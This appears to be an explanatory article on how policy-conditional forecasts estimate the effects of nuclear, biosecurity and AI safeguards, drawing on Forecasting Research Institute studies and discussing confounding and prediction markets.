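# Conditional forecasts as estimates of what AI policies would do

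## How a forecast is turned into an estimate of a policy's effect

A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to an outcome, assuming a stated condition holds. It is a policy-conditional forecast when the condition is that a policy or safeguard is in place. Comparing it with the same person's forecast without that assumption shows how much that person thinks the policy would change the risk. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* describes the idea as an if/then statement: if a government intervenes, the outcome will differ in a particular way from the one expected under the status quo.

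The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects forecasts of this kind on nuclear war, AI and biological risk. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying the accuracy of political experts. *About FRI* describes the organisation's aim as improving decisions on high-stakes issues, and lists policy-conditional forecasts as a way to find the most promising policies.

FRI usually questions experts, whom it recruits for their knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The name "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a US intelligence research programme between 2011 and 2015. Its best forecasters did better than subject experts and intelligence analysts. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025), panellists at a 2025 event attributed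 the superforecasters' advantage to structured reasoning and careful calibration (events to which they give a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time).

Researchers ask people for forecasts because rare catastrophes leave almost no data. A researcher can find out whether seat belts save lives by comparing thousands of crashes with and without them. But no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so researchers can't compare nuclear wars in which the leaders had a working hotline with those in which they didn't. Computer models help with epidemics and the climate, but they do not readily capture the politics and human decisions that lead to a nuclear war. FRI's procedure therefore relies on people's judgment, which it collects in a form that can be used in calculations.

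### The basic quantities

Let C stand for the catastrophe and A for adoption of the policy. Baseline risk is the probability of C with no condition assumed.

```
baseline risk                  P(C)
policy-conditional forecast    P(C | A)
relative risk                  P(C | A) / P(C)
absolute reduction             P(C) − P(C | A)
```

If a forecaster estimates the risk at 4% in the baseline case and 3% assuming the policy is in place, the relative risk is 0.75. That is a 25% reduction, or one percentage point in absolute terms. The relative risk is measured against the baseline here, and would be different with another comparison.

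A policymaker mostly wants the marginal effect, which is the change in risk due to adding one policy while all else that does not depend on it stays the same:

```
marginal effect = (risk with A) − (risk without A), in an otherwise identical world
```

The first four quantities can be close to this or far from it, depending on what the forecaster took the condition to mean and what the "without" side of the comparison contains.

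### FRI's nuclear study

The fullest published example of the procedure is about nuclear weapons. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that by 2045 nuclear weapons will have killed more than 10 million people within a five-year period. FRI ran the study with Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk.

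The researchers first interviewed 14 people with long experience of nuclear policy. They asked each one to imagine that by 2030 their estimate of the risk had gone up or down a lot, and to say what must have happened. From the transcripts, the researchers identified points that experts disagree on and that would change their estimates. They then wrote forecasting questions precise enough for actual events to settle.

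The first survey, which ran from March to May 2024, included questions such as whether China will invade Taiwan before 2030 and whether Iran will acquire nuclear weapons. For each event, participants gave its probability, the probability of nuclear catastrophe if it happens, and the probability of nuclear catastrophe if it does not.

The second survey, from June to August, covered policies. The researchers compiled a list from the interviews, the first survey and proposals by groups such as the Arms Control Association, then cut it to 23 with help from Open Nuclear Network's analysts and outside advisers. They wanted policies that might affect the risk, interested people in the field and had some prospect of adoption. All participants saw the six general policies, but only some saw each of the other 17, which concerned particular rivalries, such as that between India and Pakistan. Williams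 and colleagues concede that the list leans dovish, although some experts believe stronger arsenals would lower the risk by improving deterrence.

Participants read a fairly detailed description of each policy, with background, the required steps and a deadline. The crisis communications network, for instance, would be an encrypted system that could survive damage to other infrastructure, with direct lines between leaders and a governing body to run it. By 1 January 2030, every nuclear-armed state would have joined and be actively taking part. Assuming full participation leaves out much of what could go wrong. Some participants still doubted that every state would use the network, because some states have left existing hotlines unused. Participants therefore probably differed in how much of the description they took for granted.

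For each policy, participants then said how its adoption would change their forecast of catastrophe, counting only changes the policy itself would cause. They also estimated the chance that the policy would be adopted, and what that chance would be if a nonprofit team had $500 million to spend on getting it adopted.

The first survey was completed by 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, and all but three also completed the second. Experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. FRI paid $250 for completing both surveys, plus $50 an hour for work beyond the first five hours, up to a limit. It also offered prizes, to be awarded later, for good written rationales and for accuracy. Since most of the questions will not resolve for years, on some of them participants predicted each other's forecasts instead. The median expert spent about 7.5 hours and wrote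 3,800 words of rationale; the median superforecaster spent 13 hours and wrote 4,900. Few opinion polls get that much thought from a respondent, but participants had to divide their time among dozens of questions.

### What the participants estimated

The median expert put the baseline risk at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The spread was wide, especially among experts, the middle half of whom ranged from 1% to 18.5%. These are the median answers that Williams and colleagues report for the six general policies, with absolute reductions in percentage points:

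| Policy | Relative risk, experts | Relative risk, superforecasters | Absolute reduction, experts | Absolute reduction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Failsafe reviews (each nuclear-armed state looks for routes to accidental or mistaken use) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Joint risk framework for AI in nuclear command systems, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
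| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban treaty | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| US president loses sole authority to launch | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All six together | 0.50 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.3 |

The network has the largest estimated effect in both groups' forecasts, with a 25% cut according to the experts and 15% according to the superforecasters. Participants who expected a large effect often mentioned the Cuban Missile Crisis. Doubters pointed out that the network does not address the underlying causes of conflict.

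For five of the six policies, no answer in the final dataset has the policy raising the risk, partly because of how FRI cleaned the data. FRI treated any such answer as a probable mistake unless the written rationale showed that the participant meant it, but did not require this support for answers that the policy lowered the risk. The exception was the change to the president's sole authority, which 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters expected to raise the risk by slowing the US response in a crisis or weakening deterrence. FRI discarded every policy-effect answer from 13 participants, 12 of them experts. Most of these deletions may well have been right, but the cleaning rule weakens the evidence that no participant expected the other five policies to backfire.

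The forecast for the bundle is useful because the reductions forecast for single policies cannot simply be added. The experts' six reductions sum to 94%, and one more policy of middling strength would take the risk below zero. A more sensible guess is that each policy removes a fixed percentage of whatever risk the others leave, so the relative risks multiply. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a relative risk of 0.35, a 65% reduction, but they forecast only a 50% reduction for the bundle. They seem to think that the policies overlap. For example, if a failsafe review has already fixed the fault behind a false alarm, leaders do not need the network to clear the alarm up.

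The superforecasters show the opposite pattern. Their figures for the six policies multiply to 0.64, a 36% reduction, but they forecast a 42% reduction for the bundle. They may think the policies reinforce each other. Or they may have inferred that a world in which rival powers agree to all six is friendlier to begin with, though the instructions told them to leave out that sort of inference. The difference could also be an artifact of using medians. We can't tell which from the published medians alone.

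If the experts' figures are roughly right, the marginal effect of a policy shrinks as others come into force. The network alone lowers the risk to 75% of the baseline, and adding the other five policies lowers it to 50%, a further cut of one third. Those five would have cut the risk by more than half if their effects had been independent of the network and of one another. The study does not show how to divide the joint effect among the policies, because the experts gave no forecasts for other combinations.

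### What $500 million would buy

A funder cannot buy a policy outright, only a better chance of one. The expected reduction in risk is therefore a product of three numbers:

```
(rise in chance of adoption) × (relative reduction if adopted) × (baseline risk)
```

The median expert gave the crisis communications network a 15% chance of adoption, rising to 25% with the $500 million. Multiplying that 10-point increase by the 25% cut in risk and the 5% baseline gives 0.125 percentage points, or about one chance in 800 of averting a catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians (adoption rising from 10% to 18%, a 15% cut and a 1% baseline) give 0.012 points, about a tenth as much. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, so people who roughly agree on how well a policy works can still reach very different estimates of its benefit.

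Multiplying medians is only illustrative, however, because the median of a set of products is generally not the product of the medians. Suppose three experts have baselines of 0.5%, 5% and 20%, and expect the policy to cut the risk by 50%, 25% and 0%, respectively. Multiplying the median baseline of 5% by the median cut of 25% gives a reduction of 1.25 percentage points. But the experts' individual reductions are 0.25, 1.25 and 0 points, so the median reduction is 0.25 points.

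Something similar happens in the real data. The experts' median absolute reduction for the network is 0.85 points rather than 1.25, so the funding calculation gives 0.085 points rather than 0.125. The mismatch is far larger for the fissile material treaty, where 9% of 5% is 0.45 points but the median of the experts' own figures is 0.01. It is better to multiply each participant's answers and then take the median.

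The two estimates also assume different dates. Participants estimated each policy's effect as if work on it began at once, but judged its chance of being adopted by a deadline three years later. Williams and colleagues also caution against using the results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much of the policies' benefit may come from preventing wars that would kill far more than the 10 million people the study asked about.

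### Risk compared with what

All of these reductions take the baseline risk as the point of comparison, and the baseline is not the risk in a world without the policy. A person who thinks that a policy will probably happen anyway has already counted some of its benefit. If q is the chance of adoption, then

```
P(C) = q × P(C | A) + (1 − q) × P(C | not A)
```

If the baseline risk is 5%, the chance of adoption is 80% and the risk given adoption is 4%, then cases with the policy contribute 0.8 × 4% = 3.2 percentage points to the baseline. The other 1.8 points come from the 20% of cases without the policy, so the risk in those cases is 1.8 / 0.2 = 9%. The policy seems to remove one percentage point of risk when compared with the baseline, but the risk with the policy is five points lower than the risk without it.

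Rearranging the formula gives the general rule:

```
P(C) − P(C | A) = (1 − q) × [P(C | not A) − P(C | A)]
```

The reduction from baseline is a fraction 1 − q of the full gap between the risk without the policy and the risk with it, where q is the probability of adoption. For the crisis communications network, the choice of starting point makes little difference. With a 15% chance of adoption, a 5% baseline risk and a 25% reduction from baseline, the risk without the network is about 5.2%, and the reduction measured from there is 28%. The full gap may not be the policy's marginal effect, since adoption may go along with other differences in the world.

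This matters more for policies that are likely to be adopted. Ten experts considered regular high-level nuclear dialogue between the United States and China. Their median forecasts were also a 25% cut in risk, but with a 45% chance of adoption. On the same 5% baseline, the risk without the dialogue would be about 6%, and the dialogue would cut that by about 38%. Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, and participants may not have accounted for the chance of adoption this precisely when they gave a baseline. Still, two policies with the same published relative risk can differ considerably in how much risk they would remove compared with not being adopted, and a table of reductions from baseline will make the one more likely to be adopted look weaker than it is.

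FRI could have avoided the problem by also asking for the risk without each policy. The first survey did ask for forecasts both if each event happened and if it didn't, which also let FRI check whether the answers were coherent. The baseline has to lie between the two conditional forecasts, so FRI dropped answers that put both above it or both below it.

### Policies and informative events

The first survey used a different kind of condition. Participants said how their forecast would change if they knew that an event was going to happen, so their answers include both what the event would cause and what it would reveal about the world. The median expert would multiply the risk of catastrophe by about 2.3 on learning that China will invade Taiwan before 2030. Some of that increase surely comes from the danger of the war itself, but some may come from what the invasion would reveal about how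 willing governments have become to take risks.

The rationales about an accidental nuclear explosion contain both sorts of reasoning. One participant would worry more, inferring from the accident that the world is more dangerous generally. Others would worry less because they expect the shock to cause governments to improve their safeguards. Arms control appears in both surveys. In the first, an agreement between rivals could lower a forecast just because it is a sign of better relations, which is why Williams and colleagues warn that the survey's figures are not causal effects. In the second, the 25 experts who considered a US–Russian successor to the New START treaty gave a median reduction of 20%, and that figure is supposed to include only the treaty's own effect.

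For some purposes, researchers want revealing events. In *Conditional Trees*, another FRI study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions whose answers would change people's views about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, wrote 75 questions and had eight superforecasters answer them. They ranked the questions by value of information, meaning how far the answer would shift a person's forecast, weighted by how likely each answer is. The top question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale followed by an ineffective response, scored an average of 6.34% of the maximum possible. A question about restrictions on computing power, from an existing forecasting platform, scored 0.13%.

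The low score is a poor guide to whether such restrictions would work. A policy that nobody expects to pass has little value of information even if it would be very effective, because it probably won't pass and everyone has already allowed for that. The top-scoring event is one no government would want to cause, however much McCaslin and colleagues' forecasters would learn from it.

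## What FRI's studies estimated for AI safeguards and policies

How much a safeguard against the misuse of AI achieves depends on whether AI can do the dangerous thing in question, so forecasters have to assume something about AI's abilities as well as about the policy. FRI used this design in a study of biological risk released in July 2025. It asked how much large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic, and how much safeguards would then reduce it.

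### The biorisk study

The Forecasting Research Institute's memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) gives the results of a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. FRI recruited the experts from top-ranked molecular biology faculties, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, biosecurity think tanks, and past attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most of the 46 experts had a doctorate, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The superforecasters were invited because of their performance in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

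People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably take the danger more seriously than other biologists do, which may have raised the experts' estimates. But the superforecasters' answers on AI capabilities were similar to the experts'. In the nuclear study, by contrast, the experts' baseline estimate was five times the superforecasters'.

Participants forecast the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%. Participants then gave capability-conditional forecasts for thirteen scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a stated level of ability. Several scenarios assumed that AI would achieve a particular test result in the first quarter of 2026, nearly two years before the forecast period.

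One such test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at working out why a virology experiment has gone wrong. The median expert thought the risk would be 1.5%, five times the baseline, if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by about as much. Seth Donoughe, a co-author who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told TIME that safety experts have long regarded troubleshooting as a major bottleneck for terrorists who want a biological weapon.

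Someone who gives both of these answers can consistently give AI at most a 20% chance of achieving the test result, because that chance multiplied by 1.5% can't exceed the whole baseline of 0.3%. AI matched the virologists by April 2025, years before most participants expected. Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that the 0.3% is out of date and that the risk for 2028 is closer to 1.5%.

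A later FRI survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives some reason for doubt. It questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after AI had passed the test. Their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The two panels differ, so this does not prove that anyone failed to revise a forecast as promised, but it would be rash to quote 1.5% as what experts now believe.

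### From 0.3% to 1.25% to 0.4%

The questions about safeguards began with a more direct assumption about misuse. Participants imagined that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesize living influenza virus. They then said how their forecasts would change with safeguards in place. Let K stand for the 50% capability and S for the full package of safeguards. The median expert's forecasts were:

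```
baseline risk                     P(C)             0.3%
with the capability               P(C | K)         1.25%
with capability and safeguards    P(C | K and S)   0.4%
```

In the 10% scenario, too, the package brought the median expert's forecast back close to the baseline.

The effect of the safeguards is the difference between the second line and the third, which can be expressed in several ways:

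```
absolute reduction       1.25% − 0.4%           = 0.85 percentage points
relative risk            0.4 / 1.25             = 0.32, a 68% reduction
share of rise removed    0.85 / (1.25 − 0.3)    = about 89%
```

The 68% is a share of all the risk in a world with the capability, including risk that existed before AI added to it. The 89% is a share of only the risk AI added, and FRI's statement that safeguards come close to negating the increase is based on this figure. The relative risk here is measured against the risk with the capability, whereas in the nuclear study it was measured against the baseline. Using the baseline here would give 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33, which would wrongly suggest that the safeguards made an epidemic a third more likely.

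The reduction of 0.85 points also applies only if the capability exists. A government deciding before then has to multiply the reduction by the chance that the capability will arrive. If that chance is 20%, the expected reduction is 0.17 points, plus whatever the safeguards achieve if AI stays less capable. Screening orders for genetic material, for example, would presumably stop some people who had no help from AI.

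The 1.25% may already allow for some safeguards, since AI companies were working on protections when the survey took place. Suppose an expert gave the full package a 30% chance of being in force in a world with the capability. The risk without the full package would then be (1.25 − 0.3 × 0.4) / 0.7, or about 1.6%, by the earlier baseline formula. The difference in risk with and without the package would be 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.85.

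### What the safeguards were

FRI has described the AI half of the package in two ways. The key findings in its memo mention only measures against jailbreaking, which is the use of prompts designed to make a model give answers that its developer has tried to block. The fuller description, in both the memo and FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, adds a requirement that frontier models have closed weights. This means the developer keeps the model's parameters private, so people can use the model but can't download it. The abstract of the paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, refers only to "LLM safeguards". The fuller description is the better guide because FRI uses it to explain the results in both capability scenarios.

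The omission matters because requiring closed weights would be much more drastic than requiring jailbreak protections. Companies can add jailbreak protections voluntarily, and several already do, but a closed-weights rule would end the open release of the most capable models. It would also keep people from downloading those models, running them without the developer's filters and retraining them to stop refusing, which jailbreak protections can't prevent. The study therefore doesn't show that requiring only jailbreak protections and screening would reduce the risk to 0.4%.

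The other half of the package concerns companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to order from genetic sequences their customers send. When the study came out, these companies had no legal duty to check what they were making, according to TIME. In the scenario, major economies require them to screen orders and customers for signs of danger.

The joint figure does not show how much each half contributes. If the two halves worked independently and equally well, each would have a relative risk of about 0.57, because 0.57 × 0.57 is roughly 0.32. But the result would be the same if either screening or closed weights accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The halves probably overlap. An amateur needs both instructions and materials, so blocking either one might be enough, and the second safeguard would then add little. Or each might fail often on its own, and a government would need both to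 get most of the benefit. A legislature that can pass only one of them would want separate forecasts as well as the joint one.

Participants also had to decide how the capability and the safeguards could exist together. Restrictions on AI come too late if it has already taught half of all non-experts to make influenza, and it is hard to see how AI could have taught them if the restrictions work. The sharp fall in the forecasts suggests that most experts took the capability to mean what a model could do for people with unrestricted access. On that reading, the 0.4% is a forecast for a world where closed weights and jailbreak protections arrive in time and largely work. These safeguards would do much less if a company had already released a capable model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

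Each of the three medians is the middle answer to its own question, so each may have come from a different expert, although TIME attributes the 0.3% to "the average survey respondent" and the 0.4% to "the average forecaster". Suppose one expert thinks the safeguards would lower the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, another from 1.25% to 1%, and a third from 3% to 0.3%. The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the study. The difference between them is 0.85 points, or 68%, but the median reduction is only 0.25 points, and the median relative reduction is 20%. FRI's nuclear study avoided this problem by reporting the median of each participant's own reduction.

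The problem grows as forecasts vary more, and forecasts of biological risk can vary greatly. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the baseline forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, compared with less than 20-fold among experts on nuclear war. A participant at the bottom of the biological range could expect AI to multiply the risk by five and still put it at only 0.025%.

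Parry and colleagues also provide a rough check on the 1.25%. Their respondents considered a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median respondent put the chance of a major outbreak at 1.3% if half the novices in a future trial succeeded, which is close to the earlier panel's figure. In the 2025 trial, about 5% of the novices with access to LLMs completed all three tasks, and the median respondent expected only 11% to do so in a 2030 trial. The estimate for safeguards in the 50% scenario therefore applies to LLMs that help novices far more than those in the 2025 trial did.

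### When AI models make the forecasts

In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts made entirely by AI models. According to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with at most one per family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The combined forecast is the unweighted median of their four forecasts. According to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models forecast every week, and each does its own web research and gives a short rationale with its probabilities.

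The main outcome is a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. The models' median forecast was a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030 and a 6% chance by the end of 2050. The 2050 forecasts varied widely, with Opus 5 at 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 7.5%.

In AIRO's capability-conditional forecasts, each model first predicts the highest score that any AI will have on the index six months later. It then estimates the risk assuming that the score is at the 75th percentile of its prediction, a level it gives a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. In the September forecasts, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high under this assumption. That ratio would raise the combined forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

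FRI's human forecasters have answered a similar question about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts' forecasts of an AI catastrophe were:

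| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate of the risk by 2030 is about twelve times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. AIRO's factor of 1.42 isn't directly comparable, because it compares a moderately high score with no assumption. Relative to no assumption, rapid progress roughly triples the experts' figure. The factors are therefore no evidence that the AI models' forecasts depend less on capabilities than the experts' do.

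FRI presents AIRO's conditional forecasts as a way to study policy as well as capabilities. Using them to estimate a policy's effect requires knowing how much the policy would change the pace of progress. Suppose a licensing law moved ten percentage points of probability from the rapid scenario to the slow one and had no other effect on risk. By the experts' figures, it would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 by 0.1 × (5% − 1%), or 0.4 percentage points. The ten points are made up, and a real estimate would depend heavily on that number. Such a calculation would also leave out the benefit of a law that made AI safer without slowing it down.

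The forecasts for rapid progress also reflect how governments are likely to respond. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The published highlights include no estimate of how much such a restriction would reduce the risk.

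The white paper that accompanied AIRO's launch includes forecasts in which the models directly assume policy scenarios. FRI calls these forecasts preliminary, with good reason. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) reports learning from FRI's staff that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them in about late 2025.

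### Use by policymakers

No government is publicly known to have adopted or rejected a safeguard because of these estimates. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, told TIME that there are "good policy responses" to the biological risk, but that is advice to governments, not evidence that any has followed it.

Policymakers have made little use of forecasts in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that this is partly because forecasts don't show how decisions affect outcomes, and recommends conditional questions as a remedy. It also advises governments to tie changes in their plans to observable signs of AI progress. The biorisk study would suit that approach, because several of its conditions are test results that anyone can check. A legislature could pass a screening law that takes effect once AI reaches a stated score on one of these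 tests.

Alexander thinks it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously. He expects the rationalists and effective altruists who work on AI safety to be easier to persuade, and he expects forecasts to influence AI policy and which projects get grants through them.

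## When a conditional probability is not the effect of a policy

A government choosing a policy wants to know what level of risk would result from adopting it. A policy-conditional forecast may estimate something different, because some of the reasons governments adopt a policy, such as a recent disaster or improved relations between rivals, also affect the risk. A person who assumes that the policy is in place should therefore think those conditions more likely too. The resulting forecast reflects both the policy's effect and the higher probability of those conditions.

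Statisticians call it confounding when a third factor influences both whether a government adopts the policy and whether the catastrophe occurs. When this happens, even a well-informed person may need to give different forecasts for "if we learn that the law passed" and "if we make the law pass."

### A law that follows a warning

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a warning incident, in which an AI system does serious damage that falls well short of a catastrophe. An incident would mean that AI is more dangerous than people had hoped, and it would also frighten legislators into acting. The figures here are invented:

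| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 10% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 5% | 0.5% |

The law halves the risk whether or not there is an incident. Its chance of passing is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%. An incident comes first in two thirds of the cases where the law passes, while only one in 19 of the cases without the law has an incident.

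```
risk given the law           (2/3 × 5%) + (1/3 × 0.5%)      = 3.5%
risk given no law            (1/19 × 10%) + (18/19 × 1%)    ≈ 1.5%

risk if we impose the law    (0.2 × 5%) + (0.8 × 0.5%)      = 1.4%
risk if we block the law     (0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 1%)       = 2.8%
```

A perfectly accurate forecaster would give a risk more than twice as high with the law as without it, even though imposing the law would halve the risk. Compared with the baseline risk of 1.96%, the law would seem to raise the risk by 79%.

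Confounding can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose relations between two nuclear powers are equally likely to be good or bad, and the risk of war is 2% if they are good and 8% if they are bad. The two countries sign a treaty with 60% probability if relations are good and 10% if they are bad, and the treaty has no effect on the risk. The baseline risk is 5%, but the risk given the treaty is about 2.9%. The treaty would seem to cut the risk by 43%, which is more than the median expert in FRI's nuclear study expected from any of the six general policies.

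At the extreme, a condition may have no effect of its own on the risk. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, who considered a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift from LLMs. Cancelling the trial would not halve the risk, because the trial only measures an ability that people would have anyway.

### Telling forecasters to ignore the news

FRI anticipated this objection, so Williams and colleagues told participants in the nuclear study to count only a policy's causal effects. For an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia, participants were to count the cut in available weapons but not what they could infer from the agreement about relations between the two countries.

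This instruction fully answers the objection for anyone who manages to follow it. Someone who believed the figures in the warning-incident table could report 1.4% and 2.8%. People make such judgments all the time. For example, patients in intensive care die more often than other patients, but few people conclude that intensive care causes the extra deaths.

This is harder with a treaty. Participants have to imagine that the United States and Russia sign one although their relations are no better than expected, and then decide what made them sign. Signing might also improve relations, which would be a real effect of the treaty. So participants have to separate the goodwill that led to the treaty from the goodwill it produced, and two careful people could easily do this differently.

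Waiting will not show who was right either, because if the countries sign, nobody will see the same world without the treaty. Ordinary conditional forecasts can be scored over many questions whose conditions come true, but scoring causal forecasts that way could penalize people for following the instruction. In the warning-incident example, catastrophe would occur in 3.5% of the worlds where the law passed. A scorer with records from many such worlds would mark down the participant who gave the correct causal forecast of 1.4%.

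For reciprocal scoring, participants predicted the median expert's forecast of nuclear catastrophe and of five of the first survey's events, but not of the policies' effects. FRI's data cleaning may also have favoured one kind of mistake, because FRI questioned only answers in which a policy raised the risk. That check could catch a participant who took a policy as a sign of danger, but not one who took a treaty as a sign of goodwill.

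FRI could partly test the instruction by giving it to a random half of the participants. If both halves expected the same reduction from an arms control treaty, either the instruction failed or participants weren't counting the goodwill even without it. If their answers differed, FRI would know that people had responded to the instruction, but not whether they had subtracted the right amount for goodwill.

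It is unclear whether participants in the biorisk study were told to count only causal effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's memo and its post announcing the results both describe participants as saying how their forecasts would change depending on safeguards "being in place". Neither mentions an instruction to count only causal effects, nor does the paper's abstract. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% may therefore partly reflect what participants would infer about the world from the safeguards being in place, rather than what the safeguards would do.

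The design still gives some protection against confounding, because both of those forecasts assume the same level of AI capability. That is the most obvious confounder, since greater capability raises the risk and also gives governments a reason to act. Other confounders remain. Major economies that all require DNA screening may also be better at containing outbreaks, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are. Or they may be reacting to an attempted attack, which would make the safeguards look less effective than they are.

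### Slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel is a harder case because its forecasts are conditional on the speed of AI progress, which isn't a policy. The median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress, but this four-percentage-point difference isn't an estimate of how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk.

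But those worlds probably differ in other ways too. Progress might be slow because researchers have run out of ideas, investors have lost confidence, a war over Taiwan has cut off the supply of chips, or governments have imposed strict rules. Rapid progress is more likely if the United States and China are racing each other, and a race might also make developers careless. In that case, part of the extra risk comes from the race and would remain if something else slowed progress.

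The speed of progress itself surely causes some of the gap. In their written rationales, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policymakers and society less time to adapt.

The same survey also suggests that experts treated the scenarios partly as evidence about the present. Their median forecast of the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI for 2026 was $25 billion with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, even though the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and the experts answered almost halfway through 2026. Faster progress in the rest of the year could explain some of that difference. But experts probably also inferred that if the world is headed for rapid progress, AI is already helping criminals more than it seems.

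Experts don't seem to have pictured the world with rapid progress as more dangerous in general, since their forecasts imply about the same risk from causes other than AI in both scenarios. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause, which leaves about five percentage points for other causes. With slow progress, the AI figure was 2%, and experts attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of about 6.7% and a little under five points for other causes. This is rough arithmetic on medians, and it could not reveal a confounder that affects only AI risk, such as weak regulation of AI companies.

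FRI says that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the risk added by rapid progress, but its announcement doesn't explain the phrase. In statistics, partially identifying an effect means narrowing it down to a range. FRI gives no range, and the four-point gap is not an upper limit. For example, if companies moved fast mainly when their safety research was going well, the rapid scenario would also tend to have better safety research. That would offset some of the risk from speed, so the true effect of speed would be larger than four points.

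The earlier figure of 0.4 points for a licensing law is therefore right only if slow progress under the law is as safe as slow progress that comes about for other reasons.

### What conditional prediction markets reveal

People who study prediction markets have argued about the same problem for years. In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on an outcome and get their money back if a condition isn't met, so the price should approach a conditional probability. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed a form of government called futarchy that would use such markets to choose policies.

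In 2022, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gave a real example in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. Prices on a play-money site implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought the most likely explanation for the gap was that a no-fly zone could lead to fighting between NATO and Russian planes. But declaring one might also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would take other risks, such as sending tanks. Betting on an outcome that occurs well after the decision rules out the possibility that the outcome caused the decision, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because the leaders' temperament comes before both.

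A later essay, Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, uses a thought experiment with two coins to suggest that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When trading ends, the organisers flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin.

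Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, set up a market on two coins. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for a contract on coin B. If traders learn that coin B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. If it always lands heads, the trader will win. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, reports that the price of coin B soon reached about 90%.

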